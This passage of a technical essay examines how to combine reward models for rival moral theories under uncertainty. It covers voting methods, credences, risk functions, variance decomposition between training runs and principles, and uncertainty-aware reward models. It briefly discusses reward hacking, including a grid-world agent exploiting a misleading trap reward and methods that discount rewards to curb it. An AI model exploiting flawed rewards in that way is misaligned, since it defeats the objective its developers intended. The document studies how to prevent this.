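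The other method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions. Each theory's votes are weighted by its credence, and the system learns a voting strategy for each theory in competition with the others. The doomsday option didn't affect Nash voting. But in a single decision each theory uses its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence wins however little it has at stake. Nash voting also failed to find compromises.

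| Action | Utilitarianism | Duty-based theory | Variance voting, equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 |
| Let it hit five people | −5 | 0 | −0.20 |

Diversion is not the top choice under either theory. In the experiments, Nash voting essentially never chose it, while variance voting chose it when credences were similar. Nash voting did better when the theories had to save votes for a second decision or trained against unknown opponents, though its training was often unstable. All these tests used small grid worlds. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one method over the other, and they cite Arrow's theorem in voting theory as a reason to expect every method to have some fault of this kind.

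They also consider that a common scale may just be hard to find. Researchers could ask experts for scores directly, or infer a scale from the actions experts recommend. For instance, if experts with equal credence in the two theories were indifferent between the gentle reply and the frank one, a point of honesty would be worth a third of a point of welfare. The developer could use this number, but it would be based on the experts' moral judgement and only as good as that judgement.

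### Population shares and credences

Ecoffet and Lehman leave credences to the system's designer or to a survey of the people affected. A survey seems more objective, and there is now a way to fit several reward models to the distribution of people's preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if the weight on those that prefer one reply to another matches the share of people who do. If 70% of annotators prefer the first reply, reward functions with a total weight of 0.7 should score it higher. With $\hat p$ for that weight and $p^*$ for the true share, the error is

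$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2))^2\big].$$

The training method keeps the annotators' vote shares instead of reducing them to a majority label. It adds one reward model at a time, fits each to the error that remains, and then recalculates all the weights. In tests on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with AI-generated scores, sets of two to four reward models often had a lower error than any single model could achieve. A single reward function always puts the whole weight on one reply, so when 70% of annotators prefer one reply, its error is at least 0.09.

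The result describes well how preferences vary, but it isn't enough for a rule that combines moral theories. Calibration depends only on which reply each function scores higher, so multiplying one function's scores by 100 leaves the calibration perfect but can change both the mean and the minimum. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a separate policy for each reward function instead of combining the scores. A system can then show several answers, let users choose, or sample among the policies.

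The shares also don't determine which views people hold. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1. Every pair splits 50–50, and reply 2 is nobody's favourite. Every pair would also split 50–50 if people were spread equally over all six possible orders, but reply 2 would then be the favourite of a third of them. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any set that fits the data and don't claim to recover the annotators' real points of view.

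Even a perfect survey of moral views would measure how many people hold each view, not how much credence to give it. If a developer recruits annotators from another country, the share who favor each theory may change without any new argument for or against it. Other people's opinions can be evidence about which theory is correct, but someone has to judge how strong that evidence is, and whether the opinions of a thousand people who grew up with the same moral teaching count as independent. Credences in moral theories are also harder to check than forecasts. Forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance, but there is no record of which past moral theories were correct.

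*Accounting for Context* uses population shares as credences, then adjusts them for each action according to the circumstances. Its example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and a duty-based theory with 0.4. The insulin's value depends on how long a military blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well, so utilitarianism gets a reliability factor of 0.1 for the left room. Multiplying its credence by this factor and rescaling both credences to sum to 1 lowers utilitarianism's credence to 0.13 for the left room. Its credence for the right room stays at 0.6.

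The adjustment can make the robot choose an option that every theory it considers ranks lower. In a second version, act utilitarianism scores the left and right rooms at 1 and 0, and a theory that mixes moral rules with utilitarian calculation scores them at 4 and 3, so both theories prefer the left room. After adjustment, the credence in act utilitarianism is 0.6 for the left room but 0.13 for the right. The left room then averages 2.2 and the right 2.61, so the robot goes right. *Accounting for Context* defends this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total, but doesn't claim that robots ought to adjust credences this way.

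The trouble arises because the adjustment treats an estimation error as a reason to doubt a moral theory. A poor forecast of the blockade makes the utilitarian score for the left room unreliable, but it isn't evidence against utilitarianism. The robot could instead correct the score, for example by replacing it with a posterior mean, and keep the same credence in each theory for every action. If the left room still scored best under both theories after the correction, MEC would choose it.

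### Risk functions, and what data can settle

Questions about hypothetical choices can reveal how cautious someone is. For example, on five equally likely theories, reply A scores (6, 6, 6, 6, 1) and reply B scores 4 on each. Under risk-weighted expected value, a person who is indifferent between them has $r(0.8) = 0.6$, because $1 + 5 \times 0.6 = 4$. More questions would trace out the rest of her risk function. Her answers are meaningful only if the theories share a common scale, so the developer has to settle the scale first. They also describe only her attitude, and another person may answer differently without being mistaken.

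Even for ordinary estimates, where labels can show how often a bound fails, the developer has to decide how many failures to accept.

| Quantity | What data can show | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Margin around an estimate | How often it fails on labelled replies | How often it may fail |
| Offsets between repeated reward models | Each model's score for a reference reply | Nothing of moral importance |
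| Common unit for theories | Which trade-offs people or experts accept | Whether those trade-offs are right |
| Common zero for theories | How each theory ranks a proposed baseline among the options | Whether the baseline is equally good on every theory |
| Credences | How many people hold each view | How likely each view is to be correct |
| Risk function | How cautious people are | How cautious the system should be |

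## The objection that moral disagreement is also ignorance

On the argument so far, disagreement between training runs is error, but disagreement between accurate reward models of rival moral theories is not. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can object that rival theories contain errors too. If the white lie is wrong, a theory that permits it is mistaken, even if a reward model represents that theory accurately.

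The objection has four steps:

1. Every option has one true choiceworthiness, $V^*(y)$.
2. Each theory's score is an estimate of it, $V_i(y) = V^*(y) + d_i(y)$, where $d_i$ is the theory's own error.
3. Anyone who picks the option with the best combined score will tend to pick options that false theories overvalue.
4. A cautious rule corrects for this, as it does in a reward-model ensemble.

If all four are right, a developer can prefer reply B, which gets 4 from every member, to reply A, which gets (6, 6, 6, 6, 1), without any special attitude to moral risk. The realist agrees that better training data won't close the gap between the theories, but thinks better moral philosophy might.

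Several sources lean towards treating moral disagreement as ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "universal scale" approach, which places every theory's verdicts on one scale of choiceworthiness. Doubt about which theory is correct then becomes doubt about where each option lies on the scale. Ecoffet and Lehman compare moral uncertainty to uncertainty about a reward function, and remark that credences suggest that only one of the ethical reward functions may be the true one. Takeshita and colleagues repeat Bogosian's argument that a judgement based on any single theory is statistically unlikely to be right when theories disagree widely.

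### Moral uncertainty as model risk

The philosopher Zanetti, writing for the London School of Economics in 2023, proposed treating some moral uncertainty as model risk, the risk of relying on a mathematical model whose equations, or the values in them, may be wrong. He thinks moral uncertainty plausibly comes from missing information, poor understanding or cognitive limits, all of which people can usually reduce. He also thinks someone can be risk-neutral about ordinary facts but very averse to model risk.

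The models he mainly has in mind are methods for comparing theories. In one of his cases, two theories each have a credence of 0.495 and score one option at 100 and a rival at 0. A third theory has a credence of 0.01 and scores the rival at 9,999 and the first option at 0. MEC favours the rival by 99.99 to 99. If the scores are rescaled so that every theory has the same range or variance, the first option wins by 99 to 1. Someone averse to model risk would try several methods of comparison and choose an option that does reasonably well under most of them, in this case the first.

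This is a good reason to distrust the rival's tiny lead, but it gives the realist only part of what the objection needs. The models that may be faulty here are the methods of comparison, so the proposal supports caution about the scale more directly than caution about the theories. Aversion to model risk is also an attitude, whereas the fourth step claims that caution corrects a mistake. Zanetti himself argues that factual and moral uncertainty need not call for the same attitude, since risk analysts often treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. If he is right, this weakens MacAskill and Ord's parity argument but doesn't show that caution makes anyone's estimates more accurate.

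### Theories are not repeated measurements

Averaging training runs helps because their separate errors partly cancel, but moral theories don't tend to scatter around the truth. If one of five theories is correct, its error is zero, and the errors of the other four follow from their premises. Reply A is then worth either 6 or 1, so it can't be worth its mean of 5. Bogosian's argument shows that someone who follows one of five equally credible theories has only a 20% chance of following the right one. That may be a reason to hedge, but it doesn't make the average an accurate measurement of the reply's worth.

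The third step sounds like the optimizer's curse, in which selection favours overestimates. To see whether the curse applies, suppose five members score 100 replies, and all 500 scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest mean score for a reply will be about 1.12. That reply's true value depends on what the members are.

| The five members | Winner's mean score | Winner's true value, on average |
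|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates of equally good replies, each worth 0 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Theories, each with a 20% chance of being correct | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| The same theories, with a 25% chance that all five are wrong | 1.12 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the winner's whole score is error. In the second, false theories overvalue some replies, but selection doesn't tend to favour those replies over ones the correct theory rates highly. The correct theory is equally likely to be any of the five, so on average it gives the winner the same score as the false theories do.

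The third row is more favourable to the realist. It assumes that a correct theory missing from the list would give every reply an expected score of 0, whatever the other theories imply. The combined score is then too high on average, as in an ensemble. But the correction multiplies every reply's score by 0.75, which doesn't change the ranking. To justify a penalty for disagreement, the realist would have to show that the missing theory probably rates divisive replies lower than other replies.

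The objection also needs a common scale, since a false theory overvalues an option only if the value it assigns can be compared with the true value. Realism doesn't guarantee such a scale. Tarsney argues that even if real actions have degrees of value on some scale, a mistaken theory may attribute a different kind of value to them. He compares this with converting between ancient and modern units of mass. Weighing the same metal coin in both units seems to give an obvious conversion rate, but an air-filled balloon would give a different one, because Aristotle's theory and modern physics disagree about air. Some pairs of moral theories may have no case that, like the coin, suggests an obvious rate.

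### Coherent credences and mistaken ones

As the second row of the table suggests, expected choiceworthiness works like a correct posterior mean. If the credences are coherent and the theories share a scale, it already accounts for the chance that the theories favoring an option are wrong. Suppose a theory with 1% credence scores an option at 200, and every other theory scores it at 0. The option's expected choiceworthiness is 2, so MEC ranks it above an option worth 1 on every theory. Someone who chooses it will probably be disappointed, because there is a 99% chance that it is worth nothing. But she hasn't overestimated it on average, because the 1% chance that it is worth 200 makes up for the likely disappointment. If she still dislikes the gamble, she is morally risk averse.

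The reply assumes that expected choiceworthiness exists. Côté argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) that it is undefined under minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. If Côté is right, this defence of MEC fails, but the realist gains little, because the claim that MEC selects overestimates also requires MEC's scores to be defined.

A more damaging problem for the reply is that people's credences may be wrong. Write $\eta_i$ for the amount by which someone's stated credence in theory $i$ exceeds the credence that her evidence supports. She overestimates an option by

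$$\sum_i \eta_i V_i(y).$$

If every theory gives the option the same score, errors in the credences cancel, because the mistaken credences and the correct ones both add up to 1. The more the theories disagree, the more a mistake in the credences matters. For example, if the dissenting theory deserves 25% credence instead of 20%, reply A's score is 0.25 too high and reply B's is correct. A longer search can make the problem worse, because it is more likely to find an option that scores 1,000 on one theory and 0 on the rest. If the credence in that theory is 2 percentage points too high, the option is overrated by 20 points.

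So part of the objection still holds. A realist who distrusts her credences has a reason for caution other than moral risk aversion, and disagreement between theories does show where mistaken credences would do the most harm. But in the case of A and B, this reason is weak unless her credences are far off, since B is better only if the dissenting theory deserves more than 40% credence.

There is also no way to measure how large such mistakes tend to be. Tarsney reports that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer to a factual question, the answer falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. He suspects that people are overconfident in their moral judgements too.

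Even if he is right, the remedy would be to spread credence more evenly across the theories, which can raise or lower a score. Raising the dissenting theory's credence from 5% to 20%, and taking the difference equally from the others, lowers reply A's mean from 5.75 to 5. The same change raises the mean of a reply with scores of (1, 1, 1, 1, 6) from 1.25 to 2. A rule that always lowers the score when theories disagree is therefore a poor substitute for this correction.

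A realist might suggest using judgements about particular cases as labels. If a theory approves of something obviously cruel, people reasonably lose confidence in it. Tarsney describes this reasoning, in which philosophers adjust principles and intuitive judgements until they fit, as the most popular method in contemporary moral philosophy, though he adds that many philosophers regard it as deeply suspect. The method can provide evidence for changing credences in theories, but philosophers built their theories partly to fit these judgements. The judgements therefore can't be an independent test set for choosing a penalty in the way that labelled replies can for an ensemble.

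### If there is no single moral truth

Someone may reject the first step because she thinks there is no moral truth, only what different people value. Or she may think several values are real and none reduces to another, so that honesty and welfare both matter in their own right. In both cases there is no $V^*$ for the theories to estimate, and $d_i$ has no meaning.

The weights then become shares of influence rather than probabilities of being correct. They may reflect how many people hold a value or how much the value matters. Some papers treat weights both as shares of influence and as degrees of belief. *Accounting for Context* takes its credences from population shares but notes that they may also express one person's confidence. Ecoffet and Lehman define a credence as a degree of belief in a theory, then picture it as the fraction of an imaginary electorate that favours the theory.

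Suppose honesty and welfare have equal weight, and a developer has three options.

| Option | Honesty | Welfare | Mean | $r(p) = p^2$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve honesty alone | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Serve welfare alone | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Serve both in part | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the scores come from two theories of which one is correct, a person who picks the last option gives up 5 points of expected choiceworthiness to avoid a 50% chance of getting 0. If honesty and welfare both matter, there is no such risk. The first two options each abandon something valuable, and the last avoids this but scores 5 points lower on the weighted total. The risk function then no longer transforms a probability, and the formula becomes a principle of compromise between the two values. With $r(0.5) = 0.25$, the function gives three quarters of the influence to whichever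 value the option serves worse.

That principle needs a defence of its own. If honesty and welfare represent two groups of users, the developer can appeal to fairness, since each group has a claim to be heard. Theories have no such claim, as Tarsney also points out. Fairness has limits even between groups. If 90% of users cared only about honesty and 10% only about welfare, serving honesty alone would have a mean of 90, but a developer who maximised the minimum would still choose the compromise. Whether a tenth of the users should be able to force that result is a political question, and making reward models more accurate wouldn't settle it.

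Some pluralists would reject the numbers in the table altogether. Tarsney gives the example of a person who feels called to join a war of national self-defence but would have to abandon a sick relative to do so. If duties to country and family are incomparable, there is no uniquely rational choice between them, and so no correct weights for a formula.

### How the content of the theories matters

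Most proposals for handling moral uncertainty apply one rule to every set of theories and use only their scores and credences. Tarsney calls such rules "top-down". His alternative, content-based aggregation, combines theories in a way that depends on their content, including the reasons behind their verdicts. Three of his cases illustrate the difference.

Alice is unsure whether only pleasure has value or whether beauty does too. Both theories explain the value of pleasure in the same way, so a unit of pleasure can serve as their common measure, and both recommend maximising expected value. Her situation is close to the realist's picture, since she is unsure whether to add a term for beauty, but it supports MEC rather than extra caution.

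David is unsure which of two absolutist theories is correct. He could kill a man to save ten people, but the man may be an innocent threat, someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. Only one of the theories forbids killing innocent threats. Under both theories, a prohibition applies only when David thinks the act is more likely than not to violate it. If he is 80% sure the man is innocent and has 60% credence in the stricter theory, and the two doubts are independent, the probability of a violation is 48%, so he may act. Neither the mean nor the minimum would represent this reasoning, which depends on a threshold that both theories share.

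George's theories disagree about risk itself. He can take 100 for certain or a 10% chance of 2,500. He has 30% credence in a risk-neutral theory, which values the gamble at 250, and 70% in a risk-averse theory, which values it at 50. Both value the certain option at 100. If George averages these values, weighted by his credences, the gamble scores higher, at 110 to 100. If he instead averages their square roots, following the risk-averse theory's method, the certain option scores higher, at 10 to 9.69. To use either rule, he has to assume an answer to the question he is unsure about.

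Tarsney suggests that moral theories can be fully combined when their value scales have the same structure and a shared point of comparison, and the theories agree on how to handle uncertainty. When they disagree on how to handle uncertainty, he tentatively recommends relying on whatever their rules have in common, together with a principle, possibly as weak as dominance, that applies regardless of anyone's beliefs.

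The content of moral theories can therefore justify caution without relying on estimation error. If every theory in which someone has credence recommends the same aversion to risk, she has a reason to apply that aversion to her uncertainty between the theories. An ensemble of reward models provides no comparable reason, because a random seed has no implications for how to treat risk.

This is awkward for a developer who represents each theory by a reward model, because the scores leave out the reasons behind them. Tarsney imagines two versions of the view that only pleasure matters, one based on divine commands and the other on human desires. Each option could get the same score from both versions, yet he finds it plausible that the one based on divine commands should get more weight even at the same credence. The combining rule $f$ can't distinguish the two versions unless the developer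 separately supplies the reasons behind their scores.

### Which part depends on metaethics

How to describe a disagreement between two accurately modelled moral theories depends partly on whether moral truths exist. If there is one moral truth and the theories share a common scale, at least one theory is wrong, the weights are credences, and a cautious rule expresses moral risk aversion or doubt about those credences. If there is no such truth, the same disagreement may involve no mistake, the weights are shares of influence, and the cautious rule is a compromise. The claim that disagreement between theories is never ignorance is therefore too strong, because it assumes that moral realism is false.

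Whether we can check a model or a penalty against evidence doesn't depend on metaethics. A realist and a pluralist can both test whether a reward model correctly represents a duty of honesty, using replies that people have labelled according to that duty. Neither has replies labelled with the moral truth, so neither can find the right penalty for disagreement between theories by testing which constant works best, as Coste and colleagues did with a gold reward model.

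## Systems that contain both kinds of disagreement

A reward model for a moral principle can be wrong about what the principle implies. A low score from an honesty model may mean that the reply is dishonest or only that the model is wrong, and a developer with only one model per principle can't tell which from the scores. Training each model several times helps, because any disagreement between runs for the same principle must come from error.

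### Several training runs for each principle

Let $R_{im}$ be the score from run $m$ on principle $i$, with $M$ runs per principle. Write $\bar R_i$ for the average over a principle's runs and $\mu$ for the credence-weighted average of everything. The law of total variance splits the overall spread into two parts:

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{M} \sum_m (R_{im}-\mu)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{p_i}{M} \sum_m (R_{im}-\bar R_i)^2}_{\text{within principles}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,(\bar R_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{between principles}}.$$

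The split is exact because each deviation $R_{im}-\mu$ is the sum of $R_{im}-\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_i-\mu$. The cross terms cancel when the squared deviations are summed, since the deviations from a principle's own average add up to zero.

Suppose three principles have equal credence and a common scale, and four runs of each score one reply.

| Principle | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus half a standard deviation |
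|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Welfare | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fairness | 10, 10, 2, 2 | 6 | 16 | 4 |

Differences within principles contribute 16/3, or about 5.33, to the spread, and differences between principles contribute 1.56. More than three quarters of the spread therefore comes from one model giving inconsistent scores under the same principle.

The minimum over all twelve scores is 2. No principle has an average below 4, so the 2 reflects noise in the fairness model, which gave the same reply a 10 in half its runs. A nested design handles the two sources of disagreement separately. It first subtracts half a standard deviation from each principle's average, which gives 7, 4 and 4. The developer then applies a moral rule to those three numbers. MEC gives 5, risk-weighted expected value with $r(p)=p^2$ gives 4.33, and the minimum gives 4.

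Suppose a second reply scores 3 in all twelve runs. Ranking the replies by their lowest score puts the second ahead, 3 to 2. But after the correction for error, the first reply is better on every principle, so any moral rule that respects dominance will choose it.

The figure of half a standard deviation is only an illustration. Labelled replies can show how large the correction should be, which may differ between principles. The correction needs no common scale because a standard deviation is in the same unit as the scores. Only the moral rule needs a common scale, which has to come from normalisation or some other comparison.

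Four runs are not enough to trust the split completely, because averaging them leaves some error in each principle's mean. That error ends up in the part between principles. If $s_i^2$ is the variance of a single run's error, it adds on average

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\frac{s_i^2}{M}.$$

The four runs are a sample, so the estimate of $s_i^2$ for fairness divides the sum of squares by 3 rather than 4, which gives 21.3. The leftover error then accounts for about 1.19 of the 1.56, and subtracting it leaves 0.37. The apparent moral disagreement may therefore be mostly noise. With sixteen runs and the same error variance, the error's expected contribution would fall to about 0.30.

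### Merging the two steps

A rule that pools all twelve scores ignores which principle each one came from. Reply E in the next table is the reply above, and reply F has the same twelve scores arranged differently.

| | Reply E | Reply F |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 10, 10, 7, 7 |
| Welfare | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 4, 4 |
| Fairness | 10, 10, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| Variance within principles | 5.33 | 1.83 |
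| Variance between principles | 1.56 | 5.06 |
| Scores after correction | 7, 4, 4 | 7.75, 4.75, 2.5 |
| MEC | 5 | 5 |
| $r(p)=p^2$ | 4.33 | 3.83 |
| Minimum | 4 | 2.5 |

Every pooled rule, including the minimum, CVaR and the variance penalty, gives E and F the same score. But E's problem is a badly trained fairness model, which the developer could improve, while F's problem is that the principles disagree about it. Someone who follows MEC is indifferent between them after the correction, but someone who is morally risk averse should choose E.

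Pooling the two kinds of disagreement also means that one constant sets both pessimism about reward-model error and aversion to moral risk, as in Hashidate's analysis. A noisy fairness model can therefore lead the developer to raise the constant, which also increases aversion to moral risk.

### Reversing the two steps

A developer could instead apply the moral rule first, to one run from each principle at a time, and then correct for the spread among the results. For reply E, the minimums across principles in the four runs are 4, 4, 2 and 2. Their mean minus half a standard deviation is 2.5, compared with 4 in the nested order.

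The lower figure comes from taking the minimum of scores that still contain error. Suppose a reply's correct score is 5 under all three principles, and each run adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the three scores then averages 4.15, and averaging that minimum over more runs only makes the estimate of 4.15 more precise. If the developer instead averages the runs within each principle before taking the minimum, the expected minimum is 4.58 with four runs and approaches the correct value of 5 as the number of runs grows.

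With the order reversed, the corrected score also depends on how the developer numbers the runs. Suppose two principles with equal credence each have scores of 6, 6, 2 and 2. Pairing high scores with high scores gives averages of 6, 6, 2 and 2, and a corrected score of 3. Pairing high with low gives an average of 4 every time, so there is no spread to correct for and the score stays at 4. The difference between the two scores is meaningless, because nothing connects run 1 of the honesty model with run 1 of the welfare model.

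The order of the two steps doesn't matter in one case, when the developer has correct posterior means and follows MEC. Both steps are then averages, and the posterior mean of the weighted total equals the weighted total of the posterior means. The order can matter when either step is nonlinear, as every cautious rule is.

### Errors that the runs share

The split measures only the errors that differ between runs. A fuller description of a score is

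$$R_{im} = V_i + g + c_i + e_{im},$$

where $V_i$ is what the principle really implies, $g$ is an error common to every model, $c_i$ is an error common to all runs on one principle, and $e_{im}$ belongs to a single run. Only $e_{im}$ adds to the spread within principles.

The error $c_i$ shifts all four of a principle's scores together, so the formula counts it as moral disagreement. The welfare model gave reply E a 4 in every run, but those scores could all share the same error. If the model's labellers all misunderstood the instructions and welfare really implies a 7, the part between principles should be 0.22 instead of 1.56. A morally risk-averse rule would then be protecting the reply's users from an apparent moral conflict that is mostly labelling error.

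The common error $g$ cancels out of both parts, so the split can't detect shared errors like those Eisenstein and colleagues found. Building the twelve models as small output layers on one frozen language model would save a lot of compute, but it would move more of the error into $g$ and $c_i$.

The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the set of models. New labels for each principle on the optimised policy's replies can reveal $c_i$ and $g$, as long as the new labellers don't repeat the old mistake.

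### One penalty for two kinds of uncertainty

The nested design has principles at one level and training runs at the other. The systems below don't have a reward model for each moral theory, but a similar problem arises because their scores can vary both from model error and from disagreement among people.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, measured the two sources of disagreement separately but treated them alike. Their model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They interpret the standard deviations as randomness in human preferences. To measure uncertainty in the model itself, they trained three copies with different random seeds and took the largest gap between any two. They recommend discarding or penalising responses with high uncertainty of either kind because, they say, both kinds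 show that the model can't make a reliable prediction.

A large gap between copies of a reward model shows that its prediction is unreliable, but a wide spread of human preferences doesn't. If half of all people rate a response at 4 and half at 0, a model that predicts those proportions has made no mistake. Lou and colleagues report that predictions with low uncertainty were much more reliable. Some improvement would appear even if the disputed responses were perfectly good. When people split evenly, the test label is close to random, so removing those comparisons raises measured accuracy.

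It is also doubtful whether the variance in their most accurate model measures human preferences at all. They trained it by drawing a score from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared distance from the human score $R$. Averaged over the draws, with a predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this loss is

$$(\mu-R)^2+s^2.$$

The loss is smallest when $s$ is zero, no matter how much people disagree. Maximum-likelihood training does fit the spread, but it scored 91.7 on RewardBench, while the squared-error method scored 92.9.

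Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined the two sources in a single formula. An agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of five learned estimates of the action's long-term value, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that three annotators assign. With the settings used in the experiments, $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. A value of 6 falls to 3 if the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and it falls to 3 if the annotators do.

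Singha tested the formula in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, not on language models. In one grid, a trap gave a reward of 4 although the true objective penalised it.

| Agent | Trap visits in the final evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Discount for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

The improvement from 4 to 0 is relevant to shared errors. Singha explains that the five estimates can all agree on a deceptive reward, and that the annotators' disagreement still provides a warning when they do. A nested design needs this kind of outside evidence.

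However, the annotators were simulated. According to the paper's appendix, each reports the true reward plus random noise, and one of them is much noisier at traps than elsewhere. Their disagreement is therefore error by construction, and it is largest where the reward is misleading, so penalising it is justified in this experiment. The experiment gives no reason to penalise disagreement among people who understand an action equally well but value different things.

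The discount may also have made the agent too cautious. Its average true return was −4.0, better than the −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning. But an agent that used all 40 steps without reaching the goal, losing 0.1 per step, would also get −4.0. Singha, however, describes the agent as converging on the goal.

For reward models, dividing by uncertainty has a more basic fault, which is that it raises negative scores. If $\mu$ is −6, a standard deviation of 1 raises the result to −3. Singha proves that the discount lowers scores only when $\mu$ is positive. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero of the scores arbitrary, so whether disagreement raises or lowers a reply's score would depend on where the developer set zero.

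### A lower bound on a reward that everyone shares

Another approach penalises only estimation error, while allowing for differences among annotators when calculating how large that error is. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that annotator $j$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(a_j\,[R^*(y_1)-R^*(y_2)]\big).$$

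The true reward $R^*$ is the same for everyone. Annotators differ only in $a_j$, which the paper calls rationality and estimates from traits such as age, education and religion. An annotator with a large $a_j$ reliably picks the response with the higher reward, and an annotator with a negative $a_j$ tends to pick the one with the lower reward.

The method estimates the reward and the annotators' rationality together, then gives each response a confidence interval. Having to estimate rationality widens the interval. In best-of-n sampling, the cautious version picks the response with the highest lower bound,

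$$R(y) - q\sqrt{\frac{h(y)^\top S^2\, h(y)}{n}},$$

where $h(y)$ is the language model's numerical representation of the response, $S^2$ describes the uncertainty in the reward model's parameters, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $q$ sets the confidence level. The penalty shrinks with $\sqrt n$ and disappears with unlimited data. It is therefore pessimism about estimation error, and the argument for lower confidence bounds supports it.

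Liu and colleagues trained the model on comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries, then used it to choose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers. Choosing by the lower bound gave better results than choosing by the ordinary score in 17 of 20 settings, which combined four versions of best-of-n with five numbers of samples. The gains were small. For plain best-of-n with 128 samples, the average score rose from 244.3 to 249.7. The lower bound also didn't prevent overoptimisation, since the average was higher, at 299.8, with only 40 samples.

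The moral difficulty comes from assuming a shared reward. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer blunt replies, and the other 30%, who belong to one recognisable group, prefer tactful ones on every prompt. The model can fit these data by giving the minority a negative $a_j$, so that each of their votes for a tactful reply counts as evidence that the reply is worse. If they differ from the majority on only some prompts, the model can give them a lower $a_j$ and so less influence.

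The estimated traits are ambiguous in the same way. Annotators aged 55 to 64 received one of the higher rationality estimates. They may have been more careful, or their values may have been closer to those of the sample as a whole. The lower bound can't correct for confusing these two explanations, because it measures uncertainty on the assumption that the shared reward exists. More data would narrow the interval around a reward that gives the minority's values little or no positive weight.

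### Ratings with more than one peak

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of human disagreement. Its reward model uses a method from image generation. It starts with random noise and, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response, turns the noise into a set of scores in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 samples from a learned distribution, which can have several peaks, unlike a normal distribution.

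They compared the samples with repeated human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the model produced separated clusters for 37.6% of responses when the human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% when they were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when a response had received both low and high ratings. Separated clusters are therefore an imperfect sign of human disagreement, since they also appear for more than a third of the responses on which people roughly agreed.

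Drawing more samples from this model gives a more precise estimate of its learned distribution, but doesn't show whether that distribution is right. Like distributional preference learning, the model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar response. Training only one model also gives no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing among several responses. Accuracy rose in every setting, but by less than 0.4 percentage points. On maths, coding and similar tasks, where an answer is either correct or incorrect, the gain was at most 0.18 points. A wide distribution can indicate error on such tasks, so penalising it makes sense in principle, even though it helped little here.

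The penalty needs a different defence when values are disputed. If half of all people rate a response at 4 and half at 0, its mean is 2 and its penalised score is 1.2. A response that everyone rates at 1.5 would beat it. A developer might defend that choice as fairer to the people who would have got a 0, but better benchmark accuracy doesn't support that defence.

A developer also needs a way to determine the variance before penalising it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the variances in a model with normally distributed rewards. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged, but it can change which response a variance penalty favours. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$ times the variance, a response with mean 3 and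 standard deviation 1 scores 2.5 and beats a response with a certain reward of 2. After tripling, the first response scores 4.5 and loses to the second, which scores 6. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this reversal, because the penalty grows in proportion to the means.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels per response, for whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. With a separate model for each principle, someone would still have to judge whether passing the high threshold for honesty matters as much as passing the one for welfare.

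Training several diffusion reward models with different seeds would make the law of total variance useful again, with the roles of its two parts swapped. The average variance within the models would represent disagreement among people, and the variance between the models' means would represent error. A developer could then penalise the variance between models after checking it against labels, but leave the human ratings unadjusted unless there is a reason to favour the people who gave the lowest ones.
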